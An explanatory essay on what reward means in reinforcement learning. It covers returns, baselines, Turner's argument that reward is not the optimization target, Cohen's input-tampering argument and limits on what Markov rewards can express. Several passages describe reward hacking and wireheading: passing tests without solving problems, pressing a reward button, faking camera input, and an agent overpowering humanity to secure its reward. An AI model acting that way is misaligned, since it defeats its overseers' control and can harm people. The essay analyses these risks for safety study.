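# What reward means in reinforcement learning, and whether agents seek gains or avoid losses

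## Rewards, returns and penalties: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a single number, the reward, which scores what it has just done. Supervised learning uses examples that include the correct answers, whereas a reinforcement learning system has to find out which actions earn reward by trying them. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to make robots walk and to build programs that play backgammon and Go, and they now use it to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) sets out the vocabulary that most of the field uses. Its opening chapter, *Introduction*, identifies two distinguishing features of the subject, which are trial-and-error search and rewards that may come long after the actions that earned them.

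### The learning loop

In a simple example, a robot moves along a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with an exit beyond C. The robot's decision-making program is the agent. Everything the agent cannot change at will is the environment, which usually includes even the robot's motors. At each step the agent observes the state, here the robot's cell, and takes an action, left or right. A new state and a reward follow. The designer has set the reward at −1 for every step that leaves the robot in the corridor and +10 for the step through the exit. If the robot moves left from A, it hits the back wall, stays in A and receives another −1.

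The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin in every cell. In general, a policy gives each action a probability in each state.

A designer who wants the robot out of the corridor cares about the whole run more than about any one step. The quantity to make large is therefore the return, the sum of the rewards from a given moment on. Most formulas shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

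G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9 and the policy "always go right", a robot that starts in A receives −1 on reaching B, −1 on reaching C and +10 on leaving. Its return is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. Working backwards is quicker, because every return equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state. The return from C is 10, from B it is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and from A it is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2.

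A discount factor γ of 0 leaves only the next reward in the sum, while a γ close to 1 gives distant rewards almost full weight. The textbook section *Reinforcement Learning Problem* explains that γ = 0.9 can mean either that the agent prefers rewards that come sooner or that it has a 10% chance of leaving the game at each step.

The corridor task is divided into episodes. Each episode ends at the exit, and the next starts in A regardless of what happened before. Other tasks, such as controlling a chemical process that runs day and night, have no natural end. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls these continuing tasks. Discounting keeps the return finite in these tasks. A steady reward of +1 per step adds up to infinity without discounting, but to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 with γ = 0.9.

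Sometimes the designer can choose between the two forms. The same chapter describes a cart that must keep a hinged pole from falling over. The designer can treat the task as a series of episodes and give a reward of +1 for every step the pole stays up, so that the return is the number of steps until it falls. Or the designer can treat it as a continuing task and give a reward of −1 at each fall and 0 at all other times. With γ = 0.9, a first fall on the tenth step contributes −0.9⁹, about −0.39, to the return, and a first fall on the twentieth step only about −0.14. The best policy keeps the pole up for as long as possible whether the rewards are gains or losses.

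### Reward, reward function, return and value

People use the word "reward" loosely for several things, including the reward received and the reward function. The reward received is the number the agent gets after a step, which is −1 or +10 in the corridor example. The reward function is the rule that computes this number, giving +10 if the robot has left the corridor and −1 otherwise.

A learner typically receives rewards without being told the rule that produces them. *Reinforcement Learning Problem* describes a small game on a grid of 25 squares, with prizes, monsters and a repair station. The agent knows that there are 250 states, which one it is in and what reward it has just received. It does not know that some of those states mean "damaged", or that a damaged agent is penalized when the next monster appears. Visiting the repair station earns nothing by itself, so it looks pointless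 until the agent has learned from its rewards what damage leads to.

Textbooks differ on whether the reward is computed inside or outside the agent. Sutton and Barto always place the computation outside, even when the agent knows exactly how it works, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to alter it at will. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a diagram in which the agent computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with an internal goal. The formulas are the same either way, but the difference matters when a system can access the code that scores it.

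The value of a state is the return expected from it under the policy. Suppose the exit door sticks on half of the runs, holding the robot in place for one step with a reward of −1 before it opens. From C, the return is then 10 if the door opens at once and −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 if it sticks. The value of C is the average of the two, 9, although no single run has that return. An action also has a value, which is the return expected from taking it now and following the policy afterwards.

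A state's value can differ from the immediate reward it offers. In a gridworld from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an agent moves at random, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, and receives a reward of −1 whenever it bumps into the edge. One special square gives a reward of +10 for any move but sends the agent to a spot where it will probably hit the edge, so the square's value is 8.8, less than the immediate reward. Another square gives only +5 but sends the agent to a better spot, and its value is 5.3. A good agent chooses by value, but values depend on rewards because they are predictions of them.

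### How a learner uses the number

Few learning algorithms act on the raw reward alone. Most compare what happened with what they had estimated, and the difference is the prediction error:

δ = R + γV(next state) − V(state)

V is the learner's current estimate of the value. Suppose that early in training, with a door that opens at once, V(A) = 5 and V(B) = 8. The robot steps from A to B and receives −1. The prediction error is −1 + 0.9 × 8 − 5 = +1.2, so the learner raises its estimate for A, to 5.6 if it corrects half the error each time. The reward was negative, but the step turned out better than expected. A positive reward can also lower an estimate. Suppose V(C) = 12 and the robot exits from C with +10, the largest reward in the task. Nothing follows the exit, so the next value is 0 and the error is 10 + 0 − 12 = −2, which lowers the estimate for C.

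A learner can also wait until the run is over and compare the whole return with its estimate. In Sutton and Barto's example, a commuter leaves the highway expecting to drive for another fifteen minutes, but gets stuck behind a slow truck and takes twenty-three. The estimate was eight minutes too low, so a learner that corrects half the error adds four minutes to its estimate for the next day. They say this is probably too large a change, since the truck was just bad luck.

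Algorithms that adjust the policy directly often make a similar subtraction. They take a reference level b, the baseline, away from the return, and what remains is the advantage:

advantage = G − b

In this example, the baseline is 5, the current estimate for A. A run straight to the exit returns 6.2, an advantage of +1.2. A run that begins with a bump against the back wall returns −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 4.58, an advantage of −0.42. Because both returns are positive, a learner without the baseline would make both opening moves more likely, though the good one by a larger amount. Subtracting the baseline makes the bump less likely. Strictly, the advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the state, and a single run gives only a noisy estimate of that. Murphy classes the baseline as a form of variance reduction, which means making the updates less noisy.

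Sutton and Barto distinguish the reward signal from what they call the reinforcement signal, the number that multiplies the change in the learner's parameters. The two are the same in some simple algorithms but differ in most of the algorithms in their book. When they differ, a penalty, which is a negative reward, can strengthen the action that led to it.

### Maximising reward, minimising cost

Textbooks agree closely that the agent's aim is to maximise cumulative reward. In Murphy, the agent chooses the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, and *Reinforcement Learning Problem* also discounts future rewards. This aim is part of how the problem is defined. Whether a trained system comes to pursue reward as its own goal is an empirical question.

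The reward hypothesis makes a bolder claim than the definition of reward. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where the signal is the reward. "Scalar" means that the reward is a single number, so speed, safety and courtesy must all be measured on one scale. "Cumulative sum" means that the agent maximises total reward, and "expected value" means that a gamble is valued by its average total. "Received" means that the number comes to the agent from outside. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, credits the hypothesis to Richard Sutton, though their slides for the same work also name Michael Littman. The paper looks for the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, which suggests that it is not trivially true.

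Control engineers work on much the same problems but call the agent a controller and the environment a plant. They minimise a cost, such as fuel burnt or time taken. Reversing the sign turns a cost into a reward. Sutton and Barto do this for golf in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Every stroke earns −1, so the value of a ball's position is minus the number of strokes still needed to reach the hole. In the commuter example, they leave the minutes positive because the task is only to predict them, and note that a learner trying to shorten the drive would need the negative. The conversion is usually harmless, provided that nothing else about the task changes.

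### Reinforcement and punishment in psychology

Computer scientists borrowed some of these terms from psychology, and the meanings have shifted. In B. F. Skinner's tradition, "reinforcement" means that a consequence makes a behaviour more frequent, and "punishment" means that it makes the behaviour less frequent. "Positive" and "negative" indicate only whether something is added or removed. Together, these distinctions give four cases, shown here for a rat that presses a lever.

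| | Something pleasant | Something unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Added | Positive reinforcement: food arrives, and the rat presses more | Positive punishment: a shock arrives, and the rat presses less |
| Removed | Negative punishment: the food dish goes, and the rat presses less | Negative reinforcement: a running shock stops, and the rat presses more |

Negative reinforcement strengthens behaviour by taking away something unpleasant, so it is not a penalty, although people often use the term that way. Sutton and Barto warn that a negative reinforcement signal in one of their algorithms is not negative reinforcement in Skinner's sense.

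A deeper mismatch is that psychologists classify a consequence by its effect on behaviour, whereas a penalty in reinforcement learning is simply a negative number. If a teacher's scolding gives a pupil welcome attention and so produces more mischief, it counts as reinforcement, whatever the teacher intended. In the corridor, the steps from A to B and from B to C always bring −1, yet the trained robot takes them every time because every alternative is worse. The closest thing to negative reinforcement in a reward function is a maze where the robot receives −1 for each step until it escapes and nothing for reaching the exit. Actions that end the penalties then become more frequent.

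Sutton and Barto see no critical need for Skinner's distinctions in their framework, which represents both rewards and penalties with one signed number. They concede that in animals, the systems for approach and avoidance have different properties and involve different brain mechanisms.

Anyone who writes or judges a reward faces three questions. The first is what the number means, since a designer may intend it as a measure of the goal or only as a signal for steering the learner. The second is whether it matters if the learner gains something or avoids something, when the same pole-balancing task can be written either way. The third is how to specify the reward so that the policy with the highest return also does what the designer wanted.

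## Deciding what the reward stands for

In the corridor task, the robot receives −1 for every step it spends inside. The designer may have chosen that number because delay is bad for the owner. A visitor who watches the trained robot hurry to the exit might say that it dislikes the corridor. A programmer reading the training code would see a number that enters a formula and shifts the policy's parameters. All three are describing the same −1, but each would improve it differently.

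### Three readings of one number

On the first reading, the reward measures how good an outcome is to the designer. If a clean room earns +1 and a spilled bucket −5, the designer has declared that five clean rooms make up for one spill. The designer therefore has to get such exchange rates right, even for situations nobody has seen yet, because a capable learner will act on them. The errors to look for are bad outcomes that score well and good outcomes that score badly. Whether one number can express every preference a designer might have is a separate, mathematical question.

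On the second reading, the reward is what the agent wants, and cleaning is only a means of getting it, as a job is for someone who works purely for the money. The number reaches the agent through a wire, a file or somebody's finger on a button, and an agent that wants the number has a motive to take control of that route. Researchers call such a takeover wireheading, after the idea of stimulating the brain's pleasure centres through a wire. The designer therefore has to set the exchange rates correctly and also ask who can alter the reward on its way to the agent.

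The third reading treats the reward as a signal that changes the agent during training. Each reward only makes some behaviour more or less likely, so it does not have to measure anything accurately. A trainer may give a robot +0.1 for turning towards a stain, although nobody values the turn itself, and stop giving it once the habit has formed. The designer has to consider what the robot will be doing when the reward arrives, and therefore which behaviour the update will strengthen.

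One number can fit all three descriptions at once, but one description doesn't imply another. In particular, the fact that a designer trained an agent to maximise reward doesn't prove that the agent wants reward.

### Turner's argument

The best-known criticism of that inference is Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, had previously believed the inference. He begins with Sutton and Barto's description of reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", and denies that the resulting agents will, in general, seek that signal.

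He first defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that, given the choice, reliably takes reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. Collecting a lot of reward is not enough to qualify. The definition concerns only the agent's choices, so the agent need not represent reward explicitly. The corridor robot has never faced this choice, because the exit and the +10 always came together, so we cannot tell from its training record which it would pick.

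In a note added in 2023, Turner restricts the essay to model-free policy gradient methods. These adjust the policy directly from sampled returns, without building a model of the environment and planning with it. One of them, PPO, is often used to train language models.

Turner's central example is a person who goes for pizza with friends after work. The first bite releases reward in the brain, which sets off credit assignment, the process that works out which earlier thoughts and decisions led to the reward and makes them more likely next time. Those thoughts might include that it will be fun to see friends, that the pizza shop is near, that it is time to take out a wallet, and that a slice close to the mouth is ready to bite. None of them is about reward. The update strengthens an inclination towards friends and pizza, but receiving a reward does not by itself create a thought about reward.

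Turner then supposes that the diner had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, or how well it would activate the brain's reward circuitry. Credit assignment would then strengthen those thoughts, because they helped lead to the reward. If this happens often enough, the diner becomes someone who acts for the sake of reward. Turner therefore concedes that reward optimizers are possible, but he argues that the result depends on what the learner was already computing when the reward came, and that the most direct route to a reward optimizer starts with an agent that already makes decisions for reward.

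The mathematics of the simplest policy gradient methods fits this account. After a run, the learner changes its parameters θ by

Δθ = α × advantage × ∇ log π(action | state)

Here α is a small step size and π is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took. The gradient ∇ log π points in the direction that would make that action more likely. The reward affects the update only through the advantage, which sets the update's size and sign. The update doesn't inherently add a description of the reward to the network, though the network can still contain one. If it already represents reward, the update can strengthen that representation along with everything else that contributed to the action. Turner grants that real gradient updates may not correspond neatly to thoughts written in English, and he treats his model of them as provisional.

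Turner's second example replaces "reward" with "cognition-updater" to remove the word's pleasant associations. He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a cognition-updater button whenever it puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen the robot's rules of thumb for spotting, grabbing and dropping trash. Suppose the robot later understands what the button does and considers pressing it. Pressing would make it more likely to press again. Turner asks why it should care, since its training has strengthened a concern with trash but never a concern with being updated.

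He adds that a robot with the goal of putting trash in the can has a reason to leave the button alone, because it can foresee that pressing would turn it into a robot that presses buttons, and less trash would then reach the can. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, notes that such a robot might still want control of the button, to stop people from changing its values in ways it would not endorse. Pope classes this as seeking power rather than reward, but the owner would lose control of the button in both cases.

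### What theorems and selection can establish

Some theorems seem to contradict Turner. They show that, under stated conditions, a learning algorithm converges on an optimal policy, one with the highest possible expected return. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps an estimate for every state and repeatedly updates each estimate using those of neighbouring states. In the corridor, the +10 at the exit first raises the estimate for C, then B, then A. With enough updates, it would raise the estimate for A even if the exit were a thousand cells away.

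Turner argues that the theorems would have absurd implications if they applied to people. The value of an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world would propagate back to every sober person's current state, and everyone would set out to get it. People do not, because they have never tried the drug and can decline to. The theorems' guarantee covers an agent that learns by trial and error only if it keeps trying all the available actions, and a robot that did so would soon drive down the stairs. Real agents do not explore like that, so the theorems do not show that they will discover wireheading and settle on it.

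This means that wireheading is not guaranteed, but it is still possible. Turner goes further and says that a real agent's learning algorithm will not make it explore wireheading. That is plausible for a robot moving among stairs and traffic, but an agent trained in software can fail millions of times without harm, and some of those attempts may interfere with the scoring program by accident.

Another objection is that training selects for agents with high reward, so it should produce agents that pursue reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on, directly and through relatives, but produced humans, who mostly pursue food, company, status and children, and who invented contraception. This counterexample disproves the general rule that selecting for X produces something that optimises X, but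 it doesn't show how often selection has that result.

He also gives a more concrete reply. Suppose that during training an agent receives reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and that the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects, so an agent that pursues reward has neither an advantage nor a disadvantage against one that pursues the goal. Pursuing reward becomes an advantage when the reward doesn't match the task during training. If a program can pass its tests without solving the problem, for example, a policy that aims to pass the tests will outscore one that aims to solve the problem. The argument is therefore strongest when the reward is flawless, and few designers have such a reward.

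### Two claims under one title

Turner's title covers two claims, and evidence against one may not be evidence against the other. The first is that training will not lead deep reinforcement learning agents to value their reward signal intrinsically and primarily. He allows that they may come to value reward in a weaker, secondary way, as he thinks many people do, and that the choice of algorithm may matter. A trained system that reliably chose reward over the task would be a counterexample.

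Turner's second claim is that reward should not be read as a utility function. Economists use a utility function to rank outcomes by how good they are, whereas reward, he argues, changes the network that receives it. He expects this claim to hold for any algorithm that uses reward to compute local updates, whatever the trained agent's goals turn out to be. In the 2022 text, he concluded that reward is "not an optimization target at all". In the current text, he makes the milder claim that reward does not automatically describe the values of the trained AI.

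The corridor example supports Turner on the mechanism, because a step that earned −1 still raised the learner's estimate. Someone who takes the −1 to mean that the step was bad would expect the estimate to fall. Turner also cites reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate progress, as the most prominent case in which reward does not represent what anyone ultimately values.

He concludes that designers should stop looking for a reward that would be safe for an agent to maximise, and instead ask how each reward shapes the agent's thinking. That seems too strong as general advice. Designers still need a way to judge which of two finished policies is better, and expected return is a natural measure if the reward was written for that purpose. The first reading can still describe what the designer intended, even if it is a poor guide to what the agent has learned.

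The reply *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts both claims and offers what its author presents as a narrower version, that running a policy trained by current methods "does not necessarily result in" a system that acts to maximise the reward function. The words "current" and "not necessarily" account for most of the narrowing. A commenter objected that this was a different claim, not a narrower one, because maximising the function used in training is not the same as maximising the reward module's output. A robot that rewrites the module to output the largest possible number maximises only the output. The commenter also distinguished explicitly valuing something from behaving as if one did, and claims about today's systems from claims about systems at any scale. The author conceded that the restatement was probably not strictly a narrowing.

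*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* mainly adds that the researchers who design learning algorithms do want high reward, across many tasks and with little computing, and keep the methods that deliver it. The author guesses that a policy trained by Dreamer, a method built to score well across many domains, would look more like a reward maximiser in a maze than one trained by a method that was merely good enough for an experiment. Nobody in the discussion had run this test. Turner's pizza story leaves out the pressure that researchers add by choosing methods this way, since no engineer is trying to raise the score of the diner's brain.

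### Agents built to maximise reward

The second reading is true by definition for some agents, most clearly AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer can run it, because it would have to evaluate infinitely many programs. Turner agrees that AIXI would kill its operators and then wirehead forever, unless they gave it something like a constant reward. But he argues that this doesn't matter in practice, because he knows of no real training process that has AIXI as its limit.

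Hutter's framework lets researchers state exactly when such an agent would interfere with itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move, and its utility function is the last reward received. A bug lets it type a command that replaces this utility function with one that always returns 1, so it can get a perfect score without playing the good chess its designers wanted.

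Whether the agent types the command depends on how it evaluates the future. If it judges each future by the utility function it will have then, it expects the command to yield a 1 at every step, so it types it. If it uses its current utility function, it foresees that its altered successor would stop trying to win and would collect fewer rewards, so it declines. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and evaluates the future with its current utility function.

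That protects the goal but not the reward channel. If the agent's current goal is to receive a high number, another bug that fed it a constant 1 would satisfy that goal perfectly without changing it. Everitt and colleagues treat tampered evidence as a separate problem. They note that a utility function can also depend on the agent's own actions, which gives designers a way to exclude manipulation of the signal.

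### Learning where the reward comes from

Hutter defined AIXI to maximize reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) instead start from an agent that has to work out its goal from observations. They find that it can never distinguish the reward signal from what the signal refers to. If people send a large reward because they are pleased with the state of the world, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

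In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in which a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Under the first reading, this gives the designer a perfect reward.

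Everything the agent has experienced fits both the distal hypothesis, that reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis, that reward equals the number the camera records. The agent can test which is right by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If the reward matches the number on the paper, the distal hypothesis is false. No similar experiment can count against the proximal hypothesis, because every reward comes through the camera. An agent that then tries to maximise the number the camera records would do best to prevent anyone from ever removing the paper.

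Cohen's argument that this leads to disaster rests on six assumptions. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. It plans rationally under uncertainty and so sees the value of finding out which hypothesis is right. It does not regard the proximal hypothesis as vastly less plausible than the distal one. It loses little by experimenting. It has some course of action available that would let it gain enough power to secure its reward against everyone else. Finally, a sufficiently advanced agent will usually beat a weaker opponent, here humanity, in a contest that it can win. Cohen and his co-authors say in a summary for The Decoder, a technology news site, that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

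Cohen names cases where the assumptions fail. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than an explanation involving planet Earth and a computer that evaluates the game, so the program would never use a move to test that explanation. If an agent cares only about its next few rewards, experiments would not benefit it soon enough to matter. Cohen also designed a pessimistic agent that does not explore in the usual rational way. An interviewer suggested showing the agent the paper trick during training and signalling that such rewards do not count. Cohen replied that the agent could adopt a slightly longer proximal hypothesis, that reward is whatever the camera sees unless the signal is on. He thought that adding enough exceptions like this might make the proximal hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and he wanted people to investigate this.

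In the same interview, Cohen answers Turner by asking listeners to drop the word "reward" and picture an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, the agent must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing. It can interfere with that observation whether or not anyone calls it reward. Cohen also doubts that a system could maximise reward far better than any person without trying to.

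Cohen and Turner reach different conclusions, but both say that a goal in the world cannot be told apart from the signal that reports it using the training record alone. Cohen regards the claim that a chess program "just wants to win" as equivalent to his own claim that it believes reward comes from winning. He and Turner disagree about what an agent does with the ambiguity. Cohen's agent notices it and runs a test, while Turner's trash collector has no reason to care about the answer, because training has strengthened its concern with trash without raising any question about its goal. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether future tasks will force agents to work out their goals as they go. Cohen expects this of general-purpose agents in economically valuable work, but agrees that a narrowly trained system can do without it.

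He is also less impressed by evolution. In Hear This Idea he calls it slow and fairly dumb, and notes that humans are still evolving. Evolution can adapt to a new circumstance, such as the existence of sperm banks, only over generations, as some people leave more descendants than others. A training algorithm with a model of the world can generate imagined cases in which the old habits no longer earn reward, and correct the policy before such cases arise. This makes the analogy with evolution less useful for predicting what training will produce. Turner's logical point still holds, because Cohen's reasons why better selection might produce reward maximisers are additional to the bare fact of selection.

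### A learner inside the policy

Turner limits his claim to model-free methods, but Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about machine learning, argues that it fails even there, because a simple training algorithm can produce a policy that contains a more sophisticated algorithm. Gwern's example is a machine with two levers, where one usually gives a reward of 1, the other usually gives 0, and the two occasionally swap roles.

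If we train a plain network with no inputs on this machine using REINFORCE, one of the model-free methods Turner has in mind, it learns to pull the left lever. If we then stop training and swap the levers, it keeps pulling left forever. Turner's description fits this network exactly, because past rewards shaped its habit and present rewards don't change what it does.

A recurrent network, which has a memory, can be trained in the same way but with the history of its rewards as input. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever a few times, gets zero reward, and abruptly switches to the other lever, without any change to its parameters. The training algorithm has produced a policy that itself learns from reward as it runs.

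Such a policy has to approximate a calculation of the odds that the levers have swapped. Suppose that the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and that a recent swap has prior odds of 1 to 99. Each zero is four times as likely from the bad lever as from the good one, so it multiplies the odds by 4. After three zeros the odds of a swap are 64 to 99, so the network should stay, but after four they are 256 to 99, so it should switch.

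Gwern concludes that a training algorithm that does no planning may still produce systems that plan. Evolution does not plan, yet it produced people who plan to win at Go. Engineers also do the reverse when they compress a planner into a less computationally demanding set of habits. What a system optimises depends on the network, the data, the amount of computation and how long training ran.

The example refutes any argument that rests only on the label "model-free". It is weaker evidence on Turner's own test, because pulling the rewarded lever is the whole task and the recurrent network never has to choose between task and reward. The network clearly uses reward as information, but its training never offered reward delivered some other way, so the example doesn't show whether the network would take it.

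Whether a system seeks reward also depends on which part of it one means. Engineers often sample several answers from a language model and return the one that a reward model, a network trained on human judgments, scores highest. This procedure searches for high reward every time it runs, whether or not the language model itself seeks reward.

### What pretraining changes

In 2022 Turner explained why he did not expect reward-focused thoughts to arise early and take hold. If the robot puts trash away in a blue room, it could just as well think "if I put the trash away, the wall will be blue" and become obsessed with blue walls. He saw no reason to single out either this thought or the one about reward. He expected an agent to form computations about reward only after it had formed others, such as those about trash, which would by then be shaping its behaviour.

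That answer assumes a learner that starts out knowing nothing about reward. A language model has read a great deal of text before its first reward, including textbooks on reinforcement learning and stories about machines that crave points. Turner's original essay mentioned in passing that pretraining would change an agent's initial computations in ways he had not analysed. In 2025 he added a note to this answer, saying he had not understood that pretraining could supply thoughts about reward at the start of reinforcement learning, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them. He still considers the outcome a question for experiments.

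The concession weakens the part of the first claim that depends on what the agent learns first. The outcome of the pizza story depended on whether the diner was already thinking about reward, and a language model might be. The concession also weakens the argument about the robot that declines to press its button, since that robot had to start caring about trash first. It doesn't affect the objections to the convergence theorems and to the bare argument from selection, or the second claim, because a reward still acts by changing the network, whatever the network has read. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer.

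### A cleaning robot within reach of its button

Suppose a robot cleans offices. A room takes it ten steps, and on the tenth a caretaker presses a button on the wall, which gives the robot +1. The button is within reach of its arm, three steps away. With γ = 0.9, a robot that cleans room after room has a return of

0.9⁹ + 0.9¹⁹ + 0.9²⁹ + … ≈ 0.59

A robot that walks to the button and presses it on every step from the fourth onwards has a return of

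0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ + … = 7.29

A designer who takes the reward as a statement of what is good sees a mistake in the rule, because it counts the robot's press as a clean room when the room is not clean. The designer can fix this by making the reward match the actual state of the room, for instance by scoring the floor through a camera, so that pressing earns 0. The designer would then also assign values to the broken vases and the time the caretaker spends waiting.

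If the robot is trying to maximize the number itself, it can do so by holding a photograph of a clean floor up to the camera. The designer therefore has to secure every step between the floor and the number the robot receives. In the present room, a horizon of three steps would make the button worthless to the robot, but it would also make a ten-step cleaning job worthless. It does help to move the button to a locked office more than ten steps away and end each episode after the tenth step. Cleaning then earns 0.9⁹, about 0.39, and the robot has no time to reach the button.

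A designer who thinks of reward as a training signal worries most about the first few days of training, when the robot may wave its arm, hit the button by accident and receive +1. The baseline is still near zero, so the advantage is large and the update makes that movement more likely. Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can model what pressing would do. If the robot cleans thousands of rooms with a cover over the button, no update will have made pressing it more likely, and he would expect the robot to keep cleaning when the cover comes off. If the owner has also switched learning off by then, pressing the button no longer changes the robot.

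The cover is less reassuring if a pretrained language model steers the robot. The model may have learned in pretraining what a reward button is, and the caretaker's presses may reinforce the plan "clean the room, because that gets the button pressed". Such a robot cleans as well as any other while the cover is on. To find out whether it aims for a clean room or a button press, the designer has to remove the cover and offer it a choice where it can get only one of them.

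## Checking that a reward can express the goal

If a designer wants the reward to measure how good an outcome is, they have to check that some reward function can do that for their goal, because for some goals none can. To identify those goals, researchers treat a goal as a preference, meaning a ranking of policies or of the runs that policies produce, and ask whether any reward function would reproduce that ranking.

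### What a reward of 7 means

Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. They borrow a distinction from linguistics between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. Just as an active sentence and its passive counterpart describe the same event in different forms, two reward functions can contain different numbers and mean the same thing, provided they rank behaviour identically. The 7 has a meaning only when the designer ties it to a preference over behaviour and specifies how rewards combine, usually as a discounted sum.

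John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, worked out how much choice this leaves in assigning the numbers. Suppose an owner prefers a cleaned office to an untouched one, and an untouched one to an office with a broken vase. The owner is also indifferent between an untouched office for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of a clean office and a 20% chance of a broken vase. If clean counts as 1 and broken as 0, untouched must count as 0.8. The owner could instead choose 7 for clean and −3 for broken, and untouched would then be 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × (−3) = 5. Each new number is ten times the old one minus 3, and the preferences are the same.

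The owner can give the best and worst outcomes any two numbers, as long as the better one gets the larger number. Those two numbers set a positive scale and a shift, and the break-even odds then determine the rest. Other changes to the numbers alter the preference, even if they keep the outcomes in the same order. For example, squaring the first set of numbers gives 1, 0.64 and 0. The gamble is still worth 0.8, so it now beats the untouched office at 0.64.

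These utilities belong to whole outcomes. Abel and Ho say the same argument holds for reward, but the designer has less freedom to change the numbers when reward arrives step by step. Bowling and colleagues give a run with no steps a utility of zero and prove that the designer may then rescale the rewards but not add a constant to each one, because the constant would add more to a longer run.

### A task that no reward can single out

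Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. In the simplest version, Alice sorts Bob's deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, into acceptable and unacceptable ones. She then looks for a reward function under which all the acceptable policies tie for the highest return and every other policy has a lower return. The reward has to be Markov, which means that it depends only on the latest state, action and perhaps next state.

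Abel and colleagues prove that for some combinations of environment and task no such reward function exists. Abel and Ho's informal restatement goes slightly too far in claiming that every finite environment has such a task. In an environment with one state and two actions, Alice can accept the first action, the second or both, and it is easy to write a reward for each case. But an environment with two states can have a task for which no such reward function exists.

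The paper's main counterexample has two states and two actions, and Alice wants Bob to use each action in exactly one state. For example, Bob could be a robot that goes back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, and either polishes or sweeps the floor on each visit. There is enough polish for one room per round, and Alice doesn't mind which room gets it. K is the reward in the kitchen and H is the reward in the hall, with a subscript for the action.

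| Policy | Return from one round | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the kitchen, sweep the hall | K_polish + γH_sweep | Yes |
| Sweep the kitchen, polish the hall | K_sweep + γH_polish | Yes |
| Polish both | K_polish + γH_polish | No |
| Sweep both | K_sweep + γH_sweep | No |

The two acceptable returns add up to K_polish + K_sweep + γ(H_polish + H_sweep), and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones, whatever the rewards and discount factor.

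Alice can sometimes avoid this problem by letting the acceptable policies differ in return. If she objects only to polishing both rooms, the other three policies are acceptable, but any reward that makes those three tie for first place also puts the fourth in the tie. If she instead gives 1 for sweeping and 0 for polishing, polishing both rooms ranks below all three acceptable policies. However, a good learner will then always sweep both rooms.

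*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) gives an exact condition for the version with ties. Alice must be able to list allowed actions for each state so that the acceptable policies are precisely those that always choose from the lists. She can then set the reward to 0 for listed actions and −1 for all others. "Always go in the same direction" fails this test on a grid because all four directions have to be listed for every square, which also allows a robot to zigzag. The condition also shows that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only best policy, because all three actions have to be listed, which also allows a player to choose rock every time.

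Abel and colleagues also tested how often no reward can express a goal. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of a small environment, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward, and such failures became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. Designers don't choose acceptable policies at random, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens with practical goals.

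Their more useful result for a designer is an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It first computes how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, giving later visits less weight. A policy's return is then the sum of the unknown rewards weighted by these frequencies, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality. A standard solver looks for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest possible margin. If that margin is zero, no reward expresses the task. The algorithm is efficient because it compares the acceptable policies only with policies that differ from one of them in the action chosen in a single state.

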